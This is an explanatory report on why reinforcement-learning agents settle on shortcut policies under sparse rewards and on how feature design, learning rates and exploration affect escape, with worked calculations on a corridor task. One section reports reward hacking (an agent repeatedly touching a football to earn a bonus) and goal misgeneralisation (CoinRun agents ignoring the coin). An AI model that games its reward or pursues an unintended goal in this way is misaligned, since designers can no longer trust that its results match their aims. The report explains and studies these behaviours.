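# Shortcut local optima in sparse-reward reinforcement learning and how feature design escapes them

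## Sparse rewards, shortcut policies and state features

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each time step the agent is in a state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions according to its policy, which usually gives each action a probability in each state, such as 0.3 for going left and 0.7 for going right. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

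Reinforcement learning works poorly when reward is rare. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calls reward sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions, so the agent gets feedback only when it happens to reach some unknown goal. The term also covers rewards that are nearly constant, such as a fixed penalty for every step. Suppose a task gives a reward of 100 for ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. Now suppose the wrong action at the first choice gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. For the untrained agent, the small reward is the better choice, because after a correct first choice it completes the other nine only once in 512 times, for an average reward of about 0.2. An algorithm that follows the agent's average results therefore shifts towards the reward of 1, and the more often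 the agent takes it, the less it practises the remaining choices. An agent that settles there has learned a shortcut policy, which collects an easily found reward but earns less than another policy available in the same task. The small reward that draws the agent away is a decoy reward.

Designers can respond by changing the reward, the way the agent explores or the information it receives. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes how Reddy and colleagues trained a simulated glider to climb in rising air. For flights of realistic length, learning failed when the reward came at the end and depended on the altitude gained. It succeeded when the glider received a reward at every step, computed from the speed and acceleration of the vertical wind. The team also found that the choice of inputs affected how well the glider flew. The combination of wind acceleration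 and the twisting force on the wings worked best, and temperature helped little.

### Returns and two learning rules

The return is the total reward from some time onwards:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less (γ = 1 means no discounting). Returns vary from one attempt, or episode, to the next, so training tries to maximize the average return. The expected return J(θ) is the average return, counted from the start of an episode, when the agent follows the policy whose adjustable numbers are θ. J is often pictured as the height of a landscape over all possible settings of θ.

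Policy-gradient methods climb this landscape directly. The classical one, REINFORCE, runs an episode and then makes this change for each time step t:

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ)

Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at time t, and π(Aₜ | Sₜ, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to that action. ∇ ln π is the vector of derivatives of the logarithm of this probability with respect to each number in θ. It points in the direction that most increases the chance of repeating the action in that state. The step size α is a small positive number, and with discounting, the textbook version of the update also includes a factor γᵗ. A large positive return moves θ far in that direction, a negative return moves it the opposite way, and a return of zero leaves it unchanged. Many programs first subtract a baseline from Gₜ, such as an estimate of the usual return from that state, so that a lower-than-usual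 return makes the action less likely. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action.

Q-learning takes another route and estimates what each action is worth. The estimate Q(s, a) stands for the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. After every step the algorithm corrects it:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α [Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

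The term maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) is the highest current estimate among the actions available in the next state, or zero if the episode has ended. The bracketed expression is the difference between the estimate the agent can make after the step and its earlier estimate. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally takes a random one.

Sutton and Barto state that REINFORCE converges to a local optimum if its step size shrinks suitably, but that optimum may not be the best policy. Q-learning with a separate table entry for every state-action pair converges to the correct values as long as it keeps updating every pair. When reward is sparse and a decoy is close by, the agent may soon stop updating some pairs.

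### What a feature is

A state feature is a quantity that the program computes from the state or the history of the episode and gives to the policy or the value estimate as input. In a corridor with a locked door, one feature might be the agent's position, and another might be 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise.

Features enter the mathematics in a definite place. A common design, the softmax policy, gives each action a score and makes the action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. In the simplest version the score is θ·x(s, a), the features x(s, a) of that state and action multiplied by the weights in θ and added up. The direction ∇ ln π in the REINFORCE rule then equals

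x(s, a) − Σᵦ π(b | s, θ) x(s, b)

This equals the features of the action taken minus the average features of all the actions b the agent might have taken. The features therefore determine which policies are possible and which way any single experience can move the policy. Two states with identical features always get identical action probabilities, and the agent applies whatever it learns in one to the other.

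When two states have the same features, the policy must treat them alike. This is harmful when the states call for different actions, a condition known as aliasing. Suppose the key is at the left end of a corridor and the door is at the right. In the middle cell, the agent should go left if it doesn't have the key and right if it does. If position is its only feature, it goes right with the same probability p either way, so the chance that it chooses correctly on one visit of each kind is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. If a second feature records whether the agent has the key, the chance can rise to 1.

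Leaving the key out of the state features has the same effect as giving the agent no sensor for it. Sutton and Barto point out that a policy that does not depend on a variable behaves as if that variable were unobservable. Memory can replace the missing feature, since an agent that remembers visiting the left end can infer that it has the key. Murphy lists two usual ways to provide memory. One is to input the last few observations together, which misses anything older. The other is to use a recurrent network, whose internal state summarizes the past.

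### Four ways of being stuck

People often say that an agent has hit a local optimum when it stops improving well below the best possible return. The term covers at least four conditions that need different fixes.

A true local optimum is a policy that no small parameter change can improve, even though a better policy exists farther away. Even a two-round game can have one. In each round, the agent can stop or go on. Stopping in round one gives a reward of 1, going on twice gives 3, and going on once and then stopping gives 0. If the agent cannot tell the rounds apart, it goes on with the same probability p in both, and its expected return is J(p) = 1 − p + 3p². The slope is 6p − 1, which is negative when p is below 1/6. Gradient ascent from there moves p towards 0 and the return towards 1, even with more data or an exact gradient. Escaping requires a larger change to the policy, such as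 restarting at a larger p or searching distant policies.

New features can also help with a true local optimum, because they add directions in which the policy can change. Suppose the agent knows which round it is in, and let p and q be its probabilities of going on in rounds one and two. Then J = 1 − p + 3pq, which equals 1 at p = 0 for every q. The agent can therefore raise q above 1/3 without lowering J, and from there raising p increases J. But the gradient with respect to q is zero at p = 0, so the agent still has to go on in round one occasionally to learn that round two is worth playing.

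On a plateau the gradient points uphill, but it is so small that learning nearly stops. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) analyses an agent rewarded only for stopping close to a target. While the learned stopping point is far from the target, relative to the target's effective size, the reward's contribution to learning is exponentially small. The simplest case of the model, in which the agent has no features, is much harder to learn than the case with features. A softmax policy can also produce a plateau by itself. With two actions, a small change in an action's score changes its probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), so the effect is about 250 times weaker at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

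Training for long enough will, in principle, get a policy off a plateau. It is quicker to use larger or rescaled steps, start from a policy nearer the goal, or use a reward that increases on the way to the goal. Murphy describes a safe way to add such a reward. Each move from state s to state s′ earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the designer's guess at how promising a state is. The extra terms cancel along an episode apart from a constant, so they do not change which policy is best.

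In data starvation, the agent stops trying an action and so never gathers the experience that would show its worth, even though the landscape itself may be perfectly good. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated this with two actions that always pay 1 and 0. The expected return is the probability of taking the better action, so the landscape has no false peak. They used natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by the geometry of the policy, with a baseline of −1. Against that baseline even a reward of 0 counts as a gain, so each time the agent chooses the worse action, it becomes more likely to choose it again. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse action, with the largest steps doing worst. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this failure, but they also constructed a three-action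 task in which even the baseline that minimises noise can trap the agent. As a general remedy, they proved that keeping every action's sampling probability large enough at every step is sufficient for convergence.

To distinguish starvation from the previous two conditions, one can compute the gradient exactly instead of estimating it from samples, and check whether the signal returns. This is feasible when there are few actions. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) makes this comparison for a policy that selects software tools for genomics questions. The sampling method, GRPO, draws a group of six choices per question and scores each against the others. Under a uniformly random policy, 0.2% of questions gave no learning signal, compared with 20.8% under the trained policy. These included questions, 6.7% of the total, where the answer was wrong but some available set of tools could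 have corrected it. The exact calculation still gave a signal on these questions.

Plateaus and starvation can also occur together. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained bidders in a repeated auction where any bid below 5 lost and earned nothing. An episode of losing bids has a return of zero, so plain REINFORCE makes no update on a batch made up entirely of such episodes. The bidders started with bids of around 10, above the threshold. At one learning rate, all three runs improved briefly, overshot into the losing region and stayed near zero reward. Capping the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in all three runs at every setting tried. Three runs is a small sample, but the lack of an update on zero-return batches follows from the REINFORCE formula.

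Finally, the agent may already have the best policy that its features can express. Sutton and Barto give a corridor of three cells leading to a goal, with a reward of −1 per step. In the middle cell the two actions work backwards: "right" moves the agent left. All three cells look the same to the agent, so a single number p, the probability of choosing "right", describes its whole policy. Solving for the expected return from the first cell gives

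J(p) = −2(2 − p) / (p(1 − p))

The return peaks at roughly −11.66, when p = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. An agent that could tell the cells apart would choose right, left, right and score −3. More exploration or a better optimiser would not close that gap, because the learner already has the best policy its features allow. A feature that distinguishes the cells would close it, as would a memory of past moves.

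### Wrong rewards and wrong goals

Shortcut policies resemble reward hacking, since in both the agent does something easy instead of what its designer wanted. In reward hacking, however, the reward itself is wrong, and the agent scores well on it. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with an extra reward for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. This is reward hacking if repeated touching earns more total reward than winning. The agent has then found the optimum of a bad reward, and better features or exploration would only help it get there sooner. If winning would earn more under the same reward, the agent has a shortcut policy instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise lists reward hacking separately from exploration collapse, in which a policy becomes deterministic too early.

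Goal misgeneralisation appears only when conditions change. The agent is trained on the right reward and earns plenty of it, but in a new environment it competently pursues a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. In a second game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A shortcut policy, by contrast, already falls short on the training task, although people may not notice if they do not know what return is possible. The remedies therefore differ. Placing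 the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour without changing their inputs or reward.

### Three jobs for one feature

A feature such as the key can be an input to the policy, an input to the value estimate, or part of the novelty measure, and adding it to one does not add it to the others.

Including the key in the policy's input lets the agent act differently with and without it, and including it in the value estimate's input lets the program predict different returns for the two situations. In Q-learning, one input does both, because the agent chooses actions by their estimated values. Actor–critic methods use an actor for the policy and a critic that estimates values to judge the actor's choices. The two can come to rely on different things even when they receive the same image. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor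 had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value a location. A poor value estimate used only as a baseline in REINFORCE affects how noisy learning is but doesn't change the average update. If the critic supplies the learning signal, however, its errors can push the actor in the wrong direction. Near one collapse in the auction experiments, Kumar and colleagues found value errors large enough to reverse which side of the winning threshold looked better.

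An exploration bonus is an extra reward for actions that the agent has seldom tried in a given state, so the designer must decide which states count as the same. If the program counts only positions, an agent that carries the key back through a familiar corridor earns little bonus, even though it can now open the door for the first time. Counting each combination of position and key possession makes the walk back new, so the agent earns a larger bonus. Adding more features can make the bonus less useful. If the count includes the exact time, almost every state is new, and the bonus no longer favours any direction.

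## One corridor worked by hand with different feature sets

Researchers often test exploration on tasks where the agent must make many correct choices in a row before it receives any reward. Some of these tasks also include a smaller reward that can draw the agent away from the larger one. The chain in *Exploration by Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a reward of 1/1000 at the near end and 1 at the far end. In *ReversedQ* (2026), the agent can open one of two combination locks, with rewards of 0.25 and 1, and a single wrong action on the way forfeits the reward.

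The corridor below is a simpler task of this kind, invented for this report as an illustration. Its figures are calculated, not taken from an experiment.

### The task and its exact gradient

At the start, the agent can go left, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or right, which leads into a corridor of nine cells. In each cell, going right leads onwards and going left ends the episode with no reward. Going right in the ninth cell gives a reward of 10. There is no discounting, so the best policy goes right ten times and earns 10, while the shortcut policy goes left at once and earns 1.

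Let p₀ be the probability of going right at the start, and p the probability of going right in each cell. The value of the corridor, meaning the average reward of an agent that has just entered it, is V = 10p⁹. The expected return is

J = 1 − p₀ + p₀V

All probabilities begin at 1/2. The corridor is then worth 10/512, or about 0.02, and J is about 0.51.

The policy is a softmax over two actions, left and right. The score for left is always 0, and the score for right is the sum of the weights of the features that are on. Each weight changes continuously, at a rate equal to the derivative of J with respect to that weight. A program with a step size of 0.1 would take ten steps per unit of time. Because the gradient is exact, unrepresentative samples cannot cause failures.

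In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) give the gradient for a softmax policy with a separate score for each action in each state. The gradient for each score is proportional to the product of how often the agent visits the state, how likely it is to take the action there, and the action's advantage, which is how much higher the expected return is after that action than the policy's average in that state.

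At the start, the agent always makes the visit, goes right with probability p₀, and has an advantage of (1 − p₀)(V − 1) for doing so. It reaches cell number i with probability p₀pⁱ⁻¹, goes right there with probability p, and has an advantage of 10p⁹⁻ⁱ(1 − p). Multiplying these gives

- for the start's score: p₀(1 − p₀)(V − 1)
- for each cell's score: p₀V(1 − p)

The cell's number cancels out because the agent reaches later cells less often, but going right matters more there. The agent therefore learns at the same speed in all nine cells, and p stays equal across them.

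The start's score falls while V is below 1, because going left is then the better choice. The cells' scores always rise, but at a rate proportional to p₀, since the agent learns about the corridor only by entering it. V reaches 1 when p is about 0.774. Whether the agent finds the large reward depends on how small p₀ has become by then.

### No state features: a false peak

Without state features, the agent goes right with the same probability p everywhere, so

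J = 1 − p + 10p¹⁰

The slope is −1 + 100p⁹, which is zero at p ≈ 0.60, negative below and positive above. At the starting value of 1/2 it is about −0.80, so p falls towards 0 and the return rises towards 1. The policy at p = 0 is a true local optimum. If p started above 0.60, the return would climb towards 10 instead. For the slope to be positive at p = 1/2, the final reward would have to exceed 51.2.

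Here, p = 1 gives the policy that always goes right. Bhandari and Russo's *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* gives an even smaller example of the same problem, with only a left state and a right state. The reward per period is −1 for staying left, 0 for staying right and −2 for switching. The agent chooses right with the same probability in both states. If future rewards matter enough, always choosing right is best. But an agent that rarely chooses right gets −2 for switching to the right state and will probably switch straight back, so the gradient pushes it towards always choosing left.

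They trace the failure to a policy that cannot be improved state by state. If the agent switched in each state to the action that is best when it follows its old policy afterwards, then in the corridor at p = 1/2 it would go left at the start and right in the cells. A single probability cannot express this combination, so the agent cannot go right more often in the cells without also giving up the decoy more often.

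### One feature per cell: escape only on paper

Now give the start and every cell a feature of their own. As in the two-round game, separate probabilities remove the false peak.

Each cell's probability now changes at the rate

dp/dt = 10p₀p¹⁰(1 − p)²

It helps to measure progress by the agent's experience of the corridor, s, which grows at rate p₀. With ds = p₀dt, the experience needed before V reaches 1 is

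s = ∫ dp / (10p¹⁰(1 − p)²), from p = 0.5 to 0.774

This comes to about 30.2. Nearly half of that, 14.3, goes into raising p from 0.50 to 0.55, where the corridor is still worth less than 0.05.

Meanwhile the agent is learning to avoid the corridor. While V is small, p₀ falls roughly as 1/t, so s grows only as the logarithm of t. Each additional unit of experience takes almost three times as long to gather as the one before.

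The start's equation has an exact solution. If θ₀ is the start's score and g is the integral of 1 − V over s, then

θ₀ + exp(θ₀) = 1 − g

When V reaches 1, g is 26.5, so θ₀ is about −25.5 and p₀ is about 8 × 10⁻¹². The start's score, θ₀, then begins to rise, and p₀ returns to 1/2 after roughly 5 × 10¹¹ units of time. The gradient never vanishes or points towards a false peak, but no practical training run would last long enough for p₀ to recover.

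With an exact gradient, this is a plateau. An agent that learns from samples would also see too few large rewards to learn from. Suppose it uses a step size of 0.1 and runs 100 episodes per step. If it followed the average path, it would see about 19 large rewards in its first million episodes. By then p would have risen only from 0.50 to 0.52, and p₀ would have fallen to about one in a thousand. Soon most batches would contain no visits to the corridor. For a similar chain, Agarwal and colleagues warn that numerical error may cause trouble even with exact gradients.

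Kakade (2002) found the same behaviour in a two-state task in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. Staying in one state pays 1 per step, staying in the other pays 2, and moving between them pays nothing. The agent initially spent 80% of its time in the worse state. Early gradient updates made it more likely to stay in either state, but it learned faster where it spent more time, so it visited the better state even less. Its share of time there fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, and the average reward stayed near 1 for about ten million units of time. Kakade describes this as a drop in the effective learning rate of the better state.

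Starting with all actions equally likely does not prevent the problem in the corridor, although it does in simpler tasks. For a task with only one state, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that from such a start, the best action's probability never falls below its initial value. The best action in that task is best from the beginning, whereas going right at the start of the corridor becomes the better choice only after the agent has learned what to do next.

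Changing the algorithm can help without any new features. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) study agents that start out choosing a poor action almost every time. In one example, three actions give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent starts with probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Ordinary policy gradient needs more than 7,000 steps to escape. Each action's score changes in proportion to its probability, so the best action's score hardly moves. The worst action also lowers the average reward, which makes the second-best action look good by comparison.

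Mei and Osband's method gives less weight to actions that are both unlikely and worse than average. In its most extreme form, it ignores every action that is worse than average. When this form is applied to the corridor, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it, p₀ falls only to about 0.018, and the agent escapes after roughly 2,400 units of time. They also construct a case in which the method gets stuck because several states share parameters, so its success with one feature per cell may not carry over to shared features.

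### Two features: escape in about 20 units of time

Next, replace the ten separate features with two: "at start" and "in corridor". A single weight now controls the agent's behaviour in all nine cells, and it receives the gradient from each of them. The score for going right in the corridor therefore rises at the rate

9p₀V(1 − p)

The experience needed before V reaches 1 falls by a factor of nine, to 3.36. In that time g reaches only 2.95. p₀ falls to a minimum of about 0.11 after 15 units of time and is back above 1/2 after about 20.

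Samples are also much more informative. With steps of 0.1 and 100 episodes per step, an agent on the average path receives about 40 large rewards in its first 15,000 episodes, twice as many as the agent with one feature per cell receives in a million episodes.

Combining the two feature sets makes learning slightly faster again, provided the combined set has only one start feature. The score in each cell is then the sum of the cell's own weight and the shared corridor weight, so it moves at ten units of speed, nine from sharing and one from the cell's own weight. The lowest p₀ is 0.14, and the agent recovers after about 15 units of time. If the designer joins the two lists without removing the duplicate start feature, the start's score also moves twice as fast, p₀ falls to 0.013, and recovery takes about 80 units of time, four times as long as with two features.

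The results are even more sensitive to how the designer encodes the features. Suppose the two features are "always on" and "in corridor" instead of "at start" and "in corridor". Both pairs can express exactly the same policies, because with the new pair the start's score is the first weight and the corridor's score is the sum of both. But the always-on weight also affects the corridor, so learning to take the decoy at the start makes the agent less likely to go right in the corridor too. The corridor's score falls from the outset, V shrinks, and the agent never escapes.

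| Features | Lowest p₀ | Time until p₀ is back above 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| No state features | falls towards 0 | never |
| One per state | 8 × 10⁻¹² | about 5 × 10¹¹ |
| "At start" and "in corridor" | 0.11 | about 20 |
| One per state, plus "in corridor" | 0.14 | about 15 |
| "Always on" and "in corridor" | falls towards 0 | never |

Every row can express the best policy. The features differ in which policy the agent finds from the same starting point, and how soon.

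### Feature sharing as a relative learning rate

In this calculation, the two features affect only the speed of learning; they don't help by telling the agent that the cells are alike. With one feature per cell, multiplying the learning rate of the nine cell weights by nine and leaving the start's rate unchanged gives the same equations and the same path as the two features. Setting each cell's feature to 3 instead of 1 has the same effect, because the feature's size multiplies both the score and its gradient, for a combined factor of nine.

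What matters is how fast the cells learn relative to the start. Increasing every learning rate by nine speeds up both sides equally, so p₀ still falls to 8 × 10⁻¹². The lowest p₀ depends on the ratio as follows:

| Cell learning rate ÷ start learning rate | Lowest p₀ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 0.013 |
| 9 | 0.11 |

Doubling the cells' relative rate raises the lowest p₀ by a factor of more than 500,000. A designer who changes the features and sees the agent escape might credit the information in the new features, even though a different learning rate would have worked as well. Running the old features with adjusted learning rates would distinguish the two explanations.

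*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the usual reasons for using features, which are that they let a simple policy capture non-linear aspects of a task and supply knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to discover. Neither reason is needed to explain the corridor, where separate cell features can already express everything the agent needs. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* describes another way features can affect only how fast the agent learns. When feature values vary widely between episodes, the weights grow temporarily, which works like extra exploration.

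Natural policy gradient deals with the unequal rates directly. It divides out both the number of visits and the sensitivity of the probabilities to the scores. With one feature per cell, each score then changes at a rate equal to the difference in value between going right and going left. For the start this is V − 1, and the factor p₀ has gone from the cells' equations. The corridor's value at time t has a simple formula:

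V = 10e¹⁰ᵗ / (511 + e¹⁰ᵗ)

V reaches 1 at t ≈ 0.40, and p₀ never falls below about 0.43. The step size affects how long this takes but not the lowest p₀. In Kakade's two-state task, natural gradient likewise reached the best policy about 10⁷ times faster.

Natural gradient also takes the same path with "always on" as with "at start", because it measures a step by the change in action probabilities, not the change in weights. These results use exact gradients, but an agent must enter the corridor to estimate the gradient, and Chung and colleagues' two-action example shows that sampled natural gradient can starve as well.

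### When the cells need different actions

The shared corridor weight helps because the correct action is the same in every cell. Suppose instead that the correct action is right in five cells and left in four, and that any mistake still ends the episode.

With only the features "at start" and "in corridor", the agent must go right with the same probability p in all nine cells. The corridor is then worth 10p⁵(1 − p)⁴, which peaks at about 0.02 when p = 5/9. Going left at the start for a reward of 1 is therefore the best policy these features can express, so the features that helped the agent before now prevent it from learning to cross the corridor.

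Per-cell features can express the solution, and on their own they learn exactly as before because it doesn't matter which action each cell requires. Adding the shared corridor weight previously made learning ten times as fast, but here it barely helps. Five cells pull the weight toward going right and four pull it toward going left, so at first the net pull is that of a single cell. This speeds up learning in the right-going cells and cancels all progress in the left-going ones. The required experience falls only from 30.2 to about 29, and p₀ drops to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

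In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analyse this kind of conflict in a task with two situations that need different actions. Each situation has its own weight, but both also use a shared weight, so progress in either one sets back the other. The agent often masters one situation first and stalls on the second because it rarely takes the action rewarded there. In simulations that began with poor performance, about 20% of runs passed through a plateau where the average reward improved by no more than 10⁻⁵ per unit of time. The plateaus disappeared when the team either removed the shared weight or trained on data from uniformly random actions instead of the agent's own policy.

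A shared signpost feature that equals +1 in cells that need a right move and −1 in cells that need a left move would restore the speed. One weight on the signpost then serves all nine cells, and the equations are the same as for the original corridor with two features. But the designer has to know the correct action in every cell, or the environment has to contain something that reveals it.

Without such knowledge, exploration is the better remedy. Suppose a rule makes the agent go right at the start in at least one episode out of 20, however low its own p₀ becomes. With one feature per cell, the agent then gains at least 0.05 units of corridor experience per unit of time. V therefore reaches 1 after at most about 600 units of time, whichever actions the cells require, so the rule works as well for the mixed corridor as for the original. It cannot help an agent whose only features are "at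 start" and "in corridor".

### Waiting for the first large reward

The calculations so far concern policy gradients. The explanation is simpler for Q-learning, which gets stuck in the original corridor because the agent rarely receives the large reward.

A Q-learning agent keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, all starting at zero. With epsilon-greedy exploration at epsilon = 0.1, it takes a random action 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. Once it has gone left from the start and received the reward of 1, it goes right from the start only through random exploration, in 5% of episodes.

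Inside the corridor there is nothing to guide it. Mistakes pay nothing, and correct moves lead to cells whose estimates are also zero, so every estimate stays at zero and the agent chooses at random. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes the same stalemate in a combination lock, where no estimate changes until the agent happens to complete the whole sequence. The chance per episode is therefore

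0.05 × (1/2)⁹ = 1/10,240

The agent takes about 10,000 episodes on average to get its first large reward. That reward changes only the estimate for the ninth cell. The eighth cell's estimate changes the next time the agent moves from there to the ninth, and the reward's effect continues to spread back one cell at a time. Even if each update replaces the old estimate entirely, the estimate for going right from the start takes another 10,220 episodes on average to reflect the reward.

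Seemingly minor details of the program, such as how it breaks ties, greatly affect the wait for the first large reward. If it favours left, perhaps because left comes first in its list of actions, the agent goes right with probability 0.05 in each cell, and the wait rises to about 10¹³ episodes.

Sharing features between cells does not shorten the initial wait, because the agent has no useful estimate to share before its first success. More randomness helps only a little. Even an agent that acts entirely at random completes the corridor only once in 1,024 episodes on average, and each additional cell doubles the wait. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) likewise finds that, for a chain without a decoy, the expected number of episodes before the first reward grows exponentially with the chain's length.

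*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts this with tasks that involve a single choice, where epsilon-greedy exploration is somewhat inefficient but useful. In a combination lock, its losses grow exponentially with the length of the sequence. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022), a trail of small rewards leading to the goal makes the task easy for epsilon-greedy, but if the trail leads elsewhere, the agent gets stuck at the end of it and needs exponentially many episodes to find the goal.

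Systematic exploration avoids the problem. An agent that remembers which actions it has tried and always prefers an untried one would choose wrongly at most once at the start and once in each cell, so it would reach the large reward by its eleventh episode. Agarwal and colleagues similarly note that in their own chain, where policy gradients fail, established exploration algorithms such as R-MAX succeed with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the task.

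## What has been proved about policy gradients and features

With one feature per cell, the agent in the corridor found the large reward, but only after about 5 × 10¹¹ units of time. More generally, if a softmax policy has a separate score for every action in every state, exact gradient ascent eventually finds the best policy, though it may take longer than any computer could run. If actions or states share features, it may never find the best policy.

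### One score for every action in every state

Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact softmax policy gradient converges to the best policy in any discounted task with finitely many states and actions, provided the step size is small enough and episodes have some chance of starting in every state. The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes.

The corridor does not meet the condition on starting states, because every episode there begins in the same place. Without that condition, a policy that never reaches a rewarded state can have a gradient of zero, however poor it is. Agarwal and colleagues measure the problem with the distribution mismatch coefficient, D. For each state, divide the share of time that the best policy spends there by the probability that an episode starts there. D is the largest of these ratios. For policies whose adjustable numbers are the action probabilities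 themselves, they prove that

best return − current return ≤ D × G / (1 − γ)

Here G is the greatest rate at which the return would rise if the policy moved towards some other policy. When D is finite, a policy with G near zero must be nearly as good as the best one. When the best policy needs to visit a state in which no episode starts, D is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

Their example of the second case is a long chain with a single starting state and a single reward at the far end. In each state, one of four actions leads towards the reward. If the chain has 602 states and the agent chooses the correct action with probability below 1/4 in all of them, their bound puts the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹, although the return is at least 75 below the best possible. For longer chains the bound also covers the curvature, so methods that use curvature to leave flat regions would not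 help.

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, prove more generally that the gradient of any stochastic policy shrinks to zero as reward becomes sparser. The gradient is an average of ∇ ln π multiplied by the values of the actions taken. If ∇ ln π is bounded, as they assume, and the agent hardly ever collects a reward, the action values are close to zero and so is the gradient. If there is a decoy nearby, the gradient may instead be large but point towards the decoy.

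Cho and Tran respond by replacing the gradient. Their algorithm makes several copies of the policy and trains each for a few steps on its own exploration bonus. It measures how much true reward the copies earn, then adjusts the original policy so that copies trained from it would earn more. In their experiments, the algorithm beat other exploration methods on sparse-reward tasks. Their guarantee that it finds the best policy assumes that a few steps of bonus training can reach that policy from some version of the original.

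### A decoy in every state

If episodes can start anywhere, the agent gets practice in every state, and one might expect learning to be reasonably fast. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, proved otherwise. In their task, episodes start in every state with equal probability, the untrained agent chooses all actions equally often, and the gradient is exact. No state has more than three actions. To bring the average return within 0.07 of the best, softmax policy gradient needs at least

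(c₁/η) × |S|^k steps, where k = 2^(c₂/(1 − γ))

|S| is the number of states, η is the step size, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The exponent k itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent has to care about.

The task is a chain in which every main state has its own decoy, a reward of about 0.5 for stopping there. The agent can instead continue to an earlier part of the chain, which is worth nearly 1 once the agent has learned to act well there. At first, continuing is worth less than stopping, so the probability of continuing falls until the agent has almost mastered the state two places earlier. By then the agent continues so rarely that recovery is extremely slow. Learning each state takes at least roughly T^1.5 steps, where T is the number of steps needed to learn the state two places earlier. Leaving out constant factors, if one state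 takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

Starting some episodes inside the corridor would let the agent practise the cells there, even if it rarely reached them from the usual starting point. In Li and colleagues' task, the agent already has that practice, but it still waits for one state after another.

The delay comes from the algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues proved that exact natural policy gradient, with one score per state and action, comes within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000 steps. The bound does not depend on the number of states, the number of actions or the starting state.

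### When a landscape has no false peaks

Bhandari and Russo's paper with the two-state example of a bad local optimum also gives general conditions that rule such optima out. First, the features must allow the policy to improve state by state, which was impossible in the corridor because the policy had only a single probability. Second, the simpler problem of making this improvement, with each action's value held fixed at its value under the current policy, must have no bad local optima. Third, as before, the starting states must give the agent access to every state.

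The argument uses the fact that the gradient of the expected return equals the gradient of the simpler problem, with each state weighted by how often the agent visits it. If the current policy is not the best, some state has a better action, so the simpler problem has an upward direction, and therefore the expected return does too.

A table of separate action probabilities meets these conditions. A softmax policy with separate scores nearly meets them, but it can give an action a probability of exactly 1 only with infinite scores. The gradient therefore also becomes very small near bad policies that are almost deterministic, and Agarwal and colleagues needed a separate proof for the softmax case.

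### What an entropy bonus changes

Many programs add an entropy bonus to the return. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices. For two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is 0 when the agent always makes the same choice and greatest when p = 1/2.

The effect is easy to calculate for the two-round game with return J(p) = 1 − p + 3p², where gradient ascent from any p below 1/6 ends at the false peak p = 0. If the program adds τH(p) once per episode, the slope becomes

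−1 + 6p + τ ln((1 − p)/p)

The logarithm grows without limit as p approaches 0, so p = 0 is no longer a peak. At τ = 0.1, however, the false peak only moves to p ≈ 0.00005. Once τ exceeds about 0.24, the false peak disappears and the slope is positive almost all the way to p = 1. At τ = 0.25, the remaining peak is within about two billionths of p = 1, so the bonus barely reduces the return.

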